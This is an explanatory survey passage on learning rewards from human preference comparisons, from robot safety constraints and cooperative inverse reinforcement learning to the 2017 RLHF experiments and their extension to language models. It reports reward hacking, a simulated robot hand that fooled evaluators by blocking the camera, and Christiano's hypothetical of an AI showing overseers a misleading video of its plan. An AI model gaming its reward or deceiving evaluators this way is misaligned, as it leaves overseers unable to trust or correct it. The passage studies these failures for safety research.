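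They therefore let a user choose $\alpha$, $\varphi$, $a$ and $b$ through comparisons. After each set of three runs, the user said which were better and labelled each one safe or unsafe. The program estimates a single score from both kinds of answer, treating "unsafe" as a score below a fixed threshold. The threshold supplies the zero point that Bradley–Terry comparisons lack. The program then avoids settings that it expects to score below the threshold, but doesn't guarantee that it will never try one.

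A four-legged robot was tested in 120 runs, over 30 rounds in simulation, then seven indoors and three outdoors on grass. It ended up walking between the obstacles, after minor safety violations in simulation. The chosen values of $b$ were at most 0.02, compared with 0.485 from the worst-case calculation, although the chosen $a$ was higher than the calculated one. The proof based on those worst-case values therefore no longer covered the robot. The user decided how much protection against collisions, as still defined by the engineers, to give up for speed.

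Cosner and colleagues drew a reason for this design from alignment research. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016), which describes reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. A learned score also lets a robot trade harm against other goals. If a collision loses 10 points and each second saved earns 1, a robot gains a point by colliding to save 11 seconds. A hard constraint forbids the collision however much time it would save. It also applies in situations that no user has judged, where Bemporad and Piga warned against trusting a fitted cost function.

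### What the separation requires

Engineers must be able to write the constraint down, and they need a model good enough to predict whether a command will violate it. Both can be hard even for simple machines. In *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022) note that engineers can usually find a cautious barrier function by hand, but that it covers only some of the states that are actually safe. They trained a neural network to cover more of them. The network's controller had no safety guarantee during training, so a model predictive controller protected the system until training was done. They tested the method on a simple moving mass and a ball balanced on a beam.

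Research in 2025 addressed both the safety constraints and the learned preferences. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) learns a barrier function for systems that engineers have no model of. *Regularized GLISp for sensor-guided human-in-the-loop optimization* (2025) leaves the constraints unchanged and improves preference learning by combining a user's comparisons with sensor measurements. On a vehicle-suspension task, it required less effort from the user and showed which measurable quantities explained the user's choices.

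Safety limits are much harder to define for text. An engineer can measure the distance to a wall, but nobody has a formula for how misleading an answer is, so later work on constrained RLHF also had to learn its limits from human judgments. Lambert and colleagues see this change of domain as the main risk of learning preferences for language models, because the optimization methods stayed much the same while the values they were meant to serve became far vaguer.

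## Why did alignment researchers adopt preference comparisons, and what did they change?

Control engineers could enforce safety limits separately from the learned score because they knew which limits mattered. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot helicopter that automatically climbs whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them in advance, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every possible failure of a system that runs a power grid. Alignment researchers wanted such systems to learn from people what to do and what to avoid, but this seemed to need too much human time.

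### Human judgment as the expensive ingredient

Paul Christiano began writing about this obstacle in 2015, while a PhD student at Berkeley, and collected his proposals in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, reproduces the summary of Christiano's project, which was recommended for a $50,000 grant. Christiano wrote that a system pursuing an incorrect or incomplete goal could be dangerous, and that keeping a person in control of each decision would become more limiting and more expensive as AI improved.

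Christiano worked through an example in *Efficient feedback*, an essay on Arbital. Suppose a developer wants a system that answers questions. The usual approach is to train it to imitate answers written by people. The system then gets no credit for a good answer that a person would not have written, so it can't learn to outperform its teachers on topics it finds easy, or to admit ignorance of something every person knows. People could instead score the system's own answers, but training keeps changing those answers, so people would have to keep scoring new ones. Christiano proposed training an evaluator alongside the system to predict people's scores, so that the evaluator could do most of the scoring. Later papers call this evaluator a reward model.

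In *Optimizing with comparisons*, also on Arbital, he explained why people should compare answers instead of scoring them. A useful score has to register small differences in quality and stay consistent over many answers, which is hard for a person. The scale also has to shift during training, because nearly all the early answers are bad, whereas judging one answer better than another means the same thing throughout.

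Christiano allowed for people's preferences to be inconsistent. He suggested treating the comparisons as a game in which two players each propose an answer, and the player whose answer the person prefers wins. If the person's choices follow a single score, the best strategy is to propose the highest-scoring answer. If the person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the best strategy is to propose each a third of the time. The 2017 experiments instead used the Bradley–Terry model, which cannot represent such a cycle.

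Christiano also had a strategic reason for starting with something so simple: more ambitious schemes for overseeing AI need the same ingredient. A developer might want a system to explain its own decisions, for example. There are very many possible explanations, and a machine's may look nothing like a person's, so somebody has to judge the ones it actually produces. In debate, another scheme that Leike and colleagues describe, two AI systems argue about a question and a person decides which of them made the most true and useful statements. If learning from human judgment is too expensive, researchers can't test any of these schemes. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought that even the basic version was impractical, so he set out to show that it worked. (Alignment researchers later disagreed about whether doing so made AI safer.)

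### A game between a person and a robot

Another group at Berkeley started from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. A robot trained this way that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to get coffee for itself, when it should learn to bring the person some. The method also assumes that people act as efficiently as they can, as if nobody were watching, but making a cup of coffee quickly is a poor way to teach a robot to make one. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is.

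*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described the problem of learning a person's reward function as a two-player game. The person knows the reward function, and the robot knows only how likely each possible reward function is. They see each other's actions, and both receive the reward that the person's function assigns. Because they share this reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

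Their worked example shows why teaching differs from expert performance. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to a person, and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, she likes staples slightly more.

- If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot learns only that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9.
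- If she makes one of each, she gets only 1. But a robot that expects her to teach will infer that she values the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

She gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot made better decisions after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert demonstrations. A program played both the person and the robot, so the result shows that teaching would help, but not that people teach this way.

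The best joint strategy is hard to compute, and nobody can program a person to follow it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger games, including one in which a person signals which recipe she wants by waiting instead of picking up an ingredient. The paper described its approach as still far from handling the real world. Leike and colleagues objected that instead of writing a reward function, the designer has to write down how likely each possible one is. They also pointed out that if a person could observe her own reward function, as the game assumes, she could give it to the robot.

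Preference comparisons avoid that assumption, since a person can choose between two clips without knowing her own reward function. In the version of the game that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017, the person can only state such preferences. This removes most of the teaching, because the program treats every answer as a slightly unreliable report about the two clips and doesn't infer what the person was trying to convey.

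### A plan for cheap oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* linked accidents to the difficulty of getting enough human judgment. Amodei and colleagues imagined an office-cleaning robot whose real goal might be to make the user as happy as possible after the user has carefully inspected the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that after every training run, so the designers might reward the robot when no dirt is visible, and the robot might then hide the mess under a rug. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight.

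Its main proposal was to train systems that see their true reward only a small part of the time and learn to predict the rest. The researchers suggested starting with simple balancing tasks in which the system sees its reward in a random 10% of attempts, then moving to Atari games, and then to a harder task such as robot locomotion, with a person supplying the rewards directly. Christiano and Dario Amodei were authors of both this paper and the 2017 paper, which carried out much of the plan.

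The researchers considered arguments about superintelligent machines unnecessary and often too speculative, so they avoided them and presented accidents as practical problems in current machine learning. They also noted that learning from scarce rewards would probably be useful even apart from safety. An engineer could therefore adopt the technique without sharing any of the worries that had motivated Christiano.

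### The 2017 experiments

Christiano first thought of demonstrating the method with simulated labellers, programs that answer comparison questions from a known reward. Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, convinced him that real people would be more persuasive. In the resulting system, built with DeepMind, the policy trains on predicted reward while people compare new clips and a program refits the reward model to their answers. The reward model therefore keeps changing as the policy improves.

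The reward model gives each moment a number, and a clip's score $R$ is the sum of these numbers. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred})=0.9\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}+0.05$$

If clip 1 scores 10 points more than clip 2, the plain Bradley–Terry model predicts that a person will choose clip 2 about once in 22,000 comparisons, while the adjusted formula predicts once in 20. People make careless mistakes even when the answer is obvious, and under the plain model a single such mistake could badly distort the learned scores.

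The researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and averaged their predictions. The program considered ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed the ones the three models disagreed on most. This was a rough way to find informative pairs, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random.

The researchers also made sure the system could learn the goal only from the comparisons. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and hid the signal that a game had ended, since a program can infer even from that signal that something has gone wrong.

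Most of the labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They received a short description of each task and rules for judging performance, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. For a one-legged hopping robot, they had to favour movement to the right and use height only to break ties. They were mostly applying the researchers' criteria instead of their own preferences. The benchmark experiments therefore tested whether comparisons can communicate a goal that somebody already knows, which is easier than finding out what people value.

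On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 labels came close to matching training on the true reward, though it was less stable. With 1,400 labels from a simulated labeller, the system did slightly better than with the true reward. Labels from real people ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on a task with a four-legged robot, where they were clearly better. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which this robot stood upright, and that hint helped. The results with real people are weaker evidence than the others because they come from one run per task, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the tasks.

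The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels for each. With simulated labels, the system matched or nearly matched training on the real score in BeamRider and Pong. It approached that level more slowly in Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never reached it in Space Invaders and Breakout. Human labels usually did as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the system trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the real score. An untrained system almost never overtakes another car by accident, but the labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, in effect teaching the system in a way the formula did not account for.

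The researchers then trained behaviours for which no reward existed, giving the feedback themselves. Besides the backflip, they used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg. They used about 1,300 to teach the system to keep level with other cars in Enduro, although it had trouble when the scenery changed.

Christiano and colleagues had also answered the objection about cost. An Atari run needed about five hours of labelling, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and computing cost about $25. Reducing the number of labels further would save little money, at least for tasks that a contractor can judge in a few seconds.

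### Pong and the need for continuing feedback

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. In one version, they collected all the labels at the start of training and then left the reward model unchanged. On Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. It returned the ball in extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence.

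These labels came from a simulated labeller, so human mistakes can't explain the failure. They covered only the behaviour of an untrained policy, and the reward model learned only part of the real goal from them. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the labels had not covered, and there were no new labels to correct the reward model. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback should be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically".

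Amodei and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty a year earlier. They suggested that developers could train a reward function in advance and freeze it so that a system could not tamper with it, but warned that being unable to improve it might create other weaknesses. Leike and colleagues later described a clearer case from experiments that Borja Ibarz and others published in 2018. Ibarz's team froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new player against it from scratch. The predicted reward went up while the actual game score collapsed. A reward model that works well enough for the policy it was trained with can therefore fail for another.

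### What remained of APRIL

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as APRIL, the 2012 algorithm that learned from an expert's rankings. Although the details changed considerably, in both algorithms a person judges which example of behaviour is better. The algorithm then fits a score to those judgments and uses it to find better behaviour.

| | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
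|---|---|---|
| What the person compares | A whole new run with the best one so far | Two clips of one to two seconds |
| Intended judge | An expert | A non-expert with brief instructions |
| Learned score | A weighted sum over a list of situations | A neural network |
| How scores relate to choices | The preferred run should win by a margin | Bradley–Terry, with a 10% error rate |
| How the program picks a question | By how much the answer should improve the best run | By disagreement among three reward models |

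The 2017 paper describes the inputs to the earlier scores as hand-coded features, although APRIL formed its list of situations automatically. A weighted sum over a short list of either kind was too simple for Atari, where the reward model had to work from screen images.

Christiano's group got the idea of using short clips from Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, but did not need a simulator that could start both clips from the same situation. Short clips also let the group collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier experiments with less than ten times as much human time.

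This efficiency reduced human supervision. APRIL's expert judged every policy that the program selected. In the 2017 system, people saw less than 1% of the behaviour, while the policy trained continuously against the learned score. To compensate, the system selected informative clips and collected new labels throughout training. The neural network was also much harder to inspect than a list of weights.

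### Reward modelling as a general plan

Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, turned the experiment into a research programme in 2018. They assumed that results are easier to judge than to produce, and that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They argued that most people can work out what others want, and that machine learning had already succeeded with other hard-to-define concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The evidence from Atari was mixed. When Ibarz and others compared learned rewards with real scores in nine games, the two agreed well in some, including Beamrider and Q\*bert, but poorly in others, including Breakout.

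The programme also had to deal with results that people can't judge unaided, such as a new drug's delayed effects or a very long text. In recursive reward modelling, people train a system on an easier task, then use it to help them judge a harder one. To train a system that writes fantasy novels, for example, they could first train assistants to summarize the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. With the assistants' help, a person could compare two novels without reading every page. The novel-writing system could later help people judge a still harder task.

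If each system reliably helps to train the next, the argument works like a proof by induction: the first system is trustworthy, and each trustworthy system produces another. Leike and colleagues identified two ways the argument could fail. The person dividing up the judging might leave out something important, and training may then push that neglected quality in any direction. Small mistakes might also grow from one system to the next, and the researchers did not know whether they could prevent this.

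They described the approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", as long as people can provide enough feedback. They did not prove this claim, but a simple proof they gave for a different purpose is relevant to it. They proved that, in principle, a reward function exists that removes every incentive for unsafe behaviour. This function rewards the system only while its history of behaviour is one the user would find acceptable. The best policy under this reward behaves acceptably, and the proof does not depend on the user's moral views.

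The proof works because the reward can depend on everything the system has done. The Atari reward model used only the last four frames and added up its scores over time. A moral rule such as "keep your promises" depends on events much further back, and adding up scores lets many small benefits outweigh a serious wrong. So the claim of neutrality, which applies only to a single user, holds for reward functions in general but much less well for the ones researchers had trained.

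### The problems they expected to remain

Leike and colleagues listed five main challenges and did not promise to overcome them. People might be unable to provide enough feedback. The reward model might be wrong in unfamiliar situations. A policy might exploit the reward model's errors, a problem they called possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. Some outcomes are too harmful to allow even once during training. Finally, a policy might fail to learn good behaviour even from a correct reward model.

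To prevent the most harmful outcomes, such as sending a disastrous email, alignment researchers returned to the control engineers' idea of blocking actions outright instead of penalizing them, but suggested that AI systems learn these limits from people. People would then have to recognize dangerous actions in advance, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

Continuing feedback can correct a reward model that predicts people's judgments wrongly, but it doesn't help when the judgments themselves are mistaken. OpenAI reported an example in its 2017 announcement. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera, and the evaluators approved because it appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

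They could do this because they noticed the trick. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Christiano described a version that would be much harder to notice. A future AI system might show people a video of its plan's results in which a pleasant little village fills the frame, while the world outside the frame is terrible. He saw few credible solutions other than progress in interpretability, the study of what a neural network is computing internally.

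## What did robotics researchers keep, and what did they add?

In 2017, the year of the Atari experiments, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley used preference comparisons to learn how people want a car to drive. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* kept the older assumption that a reward is a weighted sum of features chosen by the designers. Such a reward has only a handful of unknown weights, so a program can track which sets of weights are still plausible and choose each comparison to narrow them down.

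### Ruling out rewards one question at a time

Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method in detail. In the simulation, an orange car shares a road with a white one. Each question specifies where the cars start and all of the white car's actions, then shows two ways the orange car could respond. Five features describe a response: staying on the road, staying in the lane, speed, heading, and distance from the white car.

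If $w$ is a person's list of weights and $\varphi$ is the difference between clips A and B on each feature, the chance of choosing A is

$$f_\varphi(w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\varphi}}$$

which is the Bradley–Terry model applied to weighted sums. At the start, the program treats all weights within a fixed range as equally plausible. After each answer, it multiplies the plausibility of each candidate by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer.

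Suppose only two candidates remain, each with a plausibility of 1. The first is a person who cares only about staying in the lane, and the second is one who cares only about distance from the white car. In clip A, the orange car keeps its lane but passes close to the white car. In clip B, it swerves out of its lane to keep clear. If A scores 2.2 higher on lane-keeping and 2.2 lower on distance, the first person would choose A 90% of the time and the second 10%. When the user picks A, the plausibilities become 0.9 and 0.1, and their total falls from 2 to 1.

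Sadigh calls this loss the volume removed. Her program looks for the question that removes the most volume even if the user gives the less informative answer:

$$\max_{\varphi}\ \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[1-f_\varphi(w)],\ \mathbb{E}[1-f_{-\varphi}(w)]\big\}$$

Either answer to the question above removes half. If A had been 2.2 better on both features, both candidates would have given it a 90% chance of being chosen, and that choice would have removed only a tenth.

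The program can't choose the difference $\varphi$ freely, because both clips must show driving that a real car could do. Instead, it searches for starting positions, steering and acceleration that produce a useful $\varphi$. This way, it can also construct situations that are rare in ordinary driving data, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

Sadigh proved that choosing the best question one at a time can remove nearly as much volume as the best planned series, given more questions. With $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many questions, it removes at least $1-\epsilon$ times as much volume, so guaranteeing 95% takes about three times as many questions. The proof does not account for errors in the search or in the sampling of weights.

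In simulations, a program with hidden weights answered the learner's questions. The learner estimated those weights more accurately than it did when the questions used random situations or when it picked questions from a ready-made set. After 200 questions, its estimates were close to the true weights. The advantage over a ready-made set disappeared when the learner could ask about feature differences directly, without finding trajectories that produced them.

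Sadigh then ran a study in which each participant answered ten questions. The program started everyone from the same reference estimate. Participants preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered weights, but most of them ended up with very similar weights. Sadigh concluded that the study did not show that people could use the method to personalize a car, and blamed the limited features and simulator. The shared starting point may also have kept the weights similar, since ten answers can change an estimate only by a limited amount.

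### Questions that people can answer

Labelling was cheap in the Atari experiments, but robotics researchers had more reason to economize. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, note that producing and labelling robot data are both usually expensive. Calculating a good question also takes time, so they generated questions in batches. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, objected that an either-or answer gives very little information about a long list of continuous weights, so they combined comparisons with demonstrations, which carry more information.

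Researchers at Stanford then found that choosing questions by how much volume they remove can produce useless ones. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible, the program may ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The answer would rule out half the possible speeds, but nobody can see the difference between the two options.

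The extreme case is a question with two identical clips. In the driving example, both candidates would choose each clip half the time. Their plausibilities would fall from 1 to 0.5, so the question would again remove half the volume, although the program would learn nothing. Bıyık and colleagues proved that under the Bradley–Terry probabilities, no question removes more volume than this one. Earlier programs had worked in practice because their imperfect searches usually stopped at another question.

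The replacement measures how much an answer should reveal about the weights:

$$\text{information gain}=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer}\mid w)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the user's answer, and the second is how unsure the user would be, averaged over the plausible weights. For the lane-or-distance question, the program predicts either answer with equal probability (1 bit) and either kind of user would be fairly sure (0.47 bits), so the gain is 0.53 bits. If the two clips are identical, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero.

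Bıyık and colleagues also added an "About Equal" answer. When two clips have equal rewards, their simulated users give this answer 46% of the time and choose each clip 27% of the time. The researchers also assigned each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and proved that the program should stop asking when even the best remaining question has a penalty greater than its information gain.

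Fifteen people tried the two methods in simulations of driving and of a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 tried them with a real Fetch robot, which has an arm on a wheeled base. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour those questions produced. But the program estimates how easy a question is with the same choice model it uses to learn, so the estimate doesn't account for clips that differ greatly in reward but are confusing to watch.

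Other researchers changed the form of the answer. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), users move a slider to show how strongly they prefer one trajectory. In a driving simulation, this worked better than a strict choice. *SIRL*, by Bobu, Liu and colleagues, addresses the reliance on features that designers choose. They ask people which two of three movements are most alike and use the answers to learn what people notice about a robot's behaviour. The program then uses that shared description to learn different people's preferences.

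### Switching a robot off as a comparison

People also reveal what they want without answering a question, for example by pushing a robot's arm away. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating all such behaviour as a choice between options. To interpret it, a designer lists what the person could have done and works out what robot behaviour each option would have led to. The probability of an option $c$ is then

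$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

where $\psi(c)$ is the resulting trajectory, $r$ is its reward, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two trajectories to choose from and $\beta=1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories that the person could have shown. For a physical correction, they are all the pushes that the person could have given.

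A person who can switch a robot off chooses between letting it finish its movement and stopping it where it is. Suppose the robot's planned movement is equally likely, by its own estimate, to be harmful, with a reward of −3, or useful, with a reward of 1. Stopping has a reward of 0. With $\beta=1$, the person would switch the robot off with a probability of 95% if the movement were harmful and 27% if it were useful. If the person does switch it off, the robot should therefore raise its estimate of the probability that the movement was harmful from 50% to 78%. An ordinary off switch only stops the robot once, but a robot that updates its estimate can also avoid that movement in future.

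The formula also changes how a robot should interpret praise and punishment. In experiments, people reward or punish a robot based on how its behaviour compares with what they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat punishment as a preference for the expected behaviour over what the robot did, rather than as a low score on a fixed scale.

Because every kind of behaviour is evidence about the same reward, a program can combine different signals by multiplying their probabilities, provided that the signals are independent given the reward. It can also choose which kind of feedback to request. In the simulated tasks that Jeon's team tried, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons were better for refining the reward estimate later. Ibarz and others had already chosen that order by hand for Atari games.

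The weakness is that designers have to guess which options the person is choosing between. If someone switches a robot off because it is time for lunch, a program that considers only whether the robot's movements were harmful or useful will draw the wrong conclusion. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong list of options can lead to a worse reward, and that a wrong model of the person can do more harm than a reward written by hand.

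The idea of learning from an off switch came from alignment research. Hadfield-Menell and others studied it in a 2017 paper as a game in which a robot decides whether to let a person switch it off. Anca Dragan worked on that paper, on the 2016 paper about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and on the robotics papers by Sadigh and Jeon. Rohin Shah of DeepMind co-wrote *SIRL*. Jeon's team thanked Christiano and Hadfield-Menell for their help and received money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. Bıyık's team had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which also funds AI safety research.

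These shared researchers helped preserve the view that a robot should remain uncertain about its reward and treat human intervention as evidence. Jeon and colleagues state this as a goal, hoping for machines that keep refining their estimate of what people want. Robotics work also had links to recommender systems. Bıyık's team cited Viappiani and Boutilier for the model of noisy choice it used, and in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* Bıyık credits an internship with Boutilier and others at Google for a view of preference learning outside robotics.

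### Thousands of answers from a program

Other researchers followed Christiano and colleagues in using neural networks as reward models. A neural network needs far more comparisons to train than a short list of weights does, and *PEBBLE* (2021) reduced the number needed.

An untrained robot moves at random, so early clips show little worth comparing. *PEBBLE* therefore first rewards the robot for exploring unfamiliar situations, without asking people to compare anything. When the comparisons start, the clips show a wider range of behaviour.

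The other change lets the robot reuse old experience. In Christiano's system, rewards calculated earlier went out of date as the reward model changed. *PEBBLE* stores the robot's past movements and recalculates their rewards whenever new answers change the model. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, identify the computation this requires as the method's main limitation.

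Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, added a method called RUNE. It trains three reward models and gives the robot a bonus for movements on which they disagree:

$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{mean}}+\beta_t\, r_{\text{sd}}$$

Here $r_{\text{mean}}$ is the average of the three predictions, $r_{\text{sd}}$ is their standard deviation, and $\beta_t$ shrinks as training goes on. Sadigh and Bıyık used uncertainty to decide what to ask a person, but RUNE uses it to decide what the robot should try. The researchers tested it on simulated arm movements and reported these average success rates over five training runs:

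| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Open a drawer | 10,000 | 98% | 100% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Unlock a door | 5,000 | 66% | 80% |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Open a door | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |

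RUNE did at least as well in every row, but the results varied widely between runs. On the door-unlocking task, the standard deviation was about 40 percentage points for both methods, so a difference of 14 or 16 points over five runs is weak evidence that RUNE is better.

A simulated labeller answered all of these questions, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward. Bıyık's participants answered 30 questions, but 10,000 comparisons would take a person 8 to 14 hours at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano's labellers needed. Spending that long may be practical for a company training one robot skill, but not for somebody who wants to adjust a robot at home.

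Simulated labellers made experiments cheap and easy to repeat, but they also hid how much the methods depended on error-free answers. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe results from B-Pref, a benchmark whose simulated labellers can make mistakes and give more weight to recent events. Both Christiano's method and *PEBBLE* performed well only when the labeller made no errors, and became much worse as its answers became more random. Bıyık's group had designed its questions to prevent such errors, which don't arise when a simulated labeller reads the true reward and can always tell 4.9 from 5.1 metres per second.

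Abdelkareem and colleagues describe another successor to *PEBBLE* that uses even fewer outside answers. Its reward model labels pairs that nobody has compared, and the program keeps the labels the model is most confident about. It also trims labelled clips to create more examples, assuming the preference stays the same. Both steps reduce the number of questions needed, but the model's confident mistakes become training data, and trimming may remove the moment that explains a preference, such as when a robot drops something.

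Liang and colleagues mention alignment concerns in their introduction, citing Amodei and colleagues on the difficulty of writing social norms into a reward. Their experiments measure whether a simulated arm completes its task. A bonus for uncertain movements is harmless in simulation, but it would reward a real robot working near people for trying things that nobody has judged.

### Safety on physical robots

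Sadigh used comparisons to estimate how wrong a learned reward might be. In her dissertation, a self-driving car predicts a human driver's actions from a reward function learned from data. If this function is never wrong by more than $\delta$, the driver might take any action whose learned reward is within $2\delta$ of the best one, because the true reward could be $\delta$ higher for that action and $\delta$ lower for the predicted one. For example, if the best action scores 10 and $\delta$ is 1, the car's designers have to consider every action that scores above 8.

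Her program searches those actions for the one with the worst result for the car, and in a driving example it found actions that could lead to a collision. People compare trajectories, and the program estimates the error bound $\delta$ from how far their answers depart from the learned reward. Engineers can use it to look for accidents before anyone drives the car, although it covers only errors within the estimated bound.

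Jeon and colleagues similarly distinguished taste from safety. They thought it might be desirable to let users change a home robot's reward, but warned that this takes control away from its designers. They wrote that the designers of a self-driving car might need to set some fixed constraints before the car starts learning from users.

Training can also be dangerous, since a robot has to move before anyone can judge its movements. *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* moves training into a simulation learned from past real-world trajectories. A user plays through situations in the simulation, then says which pieces of the recorded play they prefer. This lets the user judge dangerous behaviour without it happening in the real world, but only if the simulation predicts its consequences correctly.

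More recently, robotics researchers have brought methods back from language models. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Developers usually train it first to imitate demonstrations, and some now tune it further with versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The score of a run is

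$$\beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the tuned model gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\pi_0$ is the probability from the starting model. The laws of physics also affect how likely a run is, but they affect it equally under both models and cancel out. Training raises the score of the preferred run relative to the other, using the Bradley–Terry formula. If tuning makes each of 100 actions in the preferred run 1% more likely and leaves the other run unchanged, then with $\beta=1$ the gap is about 1 and the predicted preference is 73%.

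Work on language models gave this approach a way to learn from pairs with little computation. In robotics, developers can create those pairs automatically by comparing a successful attempt with a failed one, without asking anyone which movement they prefer. The label then covers the whole attempt, so training may discourage 99 sensible actions because the robot dropped the cup on the last one. Training also rewards safe movement only if whoever labels the attempts counts a near-collision as a failure.

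Preference-based tuning makes unsafe actions less likely but doesn't rule them out, so engineers may still want a control barrier function between the model and the motors. Such a function is hard to write for an instruction like "put the medicine away", because a smooth, collision-free movement may still leave the bottle within a child's reach.

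## What changed when the method moved from simulated robots to text?

In 2019 a group at OpenAI that included Christiano and Dario Amodei applied the method from the Atari experiments to a language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), they gave two reasons for doing so: training a model only to imitate text doesn't correct the mistakes it makes when it writes by itself, and safety schemes such as debate need systems that people can talk with.

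The formula for turning choices into scores barely changed. The problem became simpler because a system that writes an answer doesn't have to plan actions in a changing environment, but it also became harder because nobody could check the result against a known score.

### Choosing among four continuations

Ziegler's group started with GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters, and gave it four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one in a happy style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarize news articles and to summarize Reddit posts.

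1. The model writes four continuations of the same passage, and a contractor picks the best. Reading the passage takes time, so four options make better use of each reading than two.
2. A program fits a reward model to the choices. If the continuations have scores $r_0$ to $r_3$, the predicted chance that the contractor picks continuation $b$ is

$$P(b)=\frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}$$

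The reward model scores each continuation, and the scores predict how often people will pick it. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With four continuations scored 2, 1, 1 and 0, the reward model predicts that people will pick the first 53% of the time. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the language model to maximize the score minus a penalty for differing from the starting model. In some runs, contractors keep judging new text as the language model improves, and the program refits the reward model 19 more times.

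The reward model was itself a copy of GPT-2, with a new final layer that produced a score instead of predicting the next word. It could already process English, so it only had to learn from the labels which texts people prefer.

### The KL penalty

Let $\rho$ be the starting model, $\pi$ the model in training, $x$ the passage and $y$ the continuation. The algorithm maximizes

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

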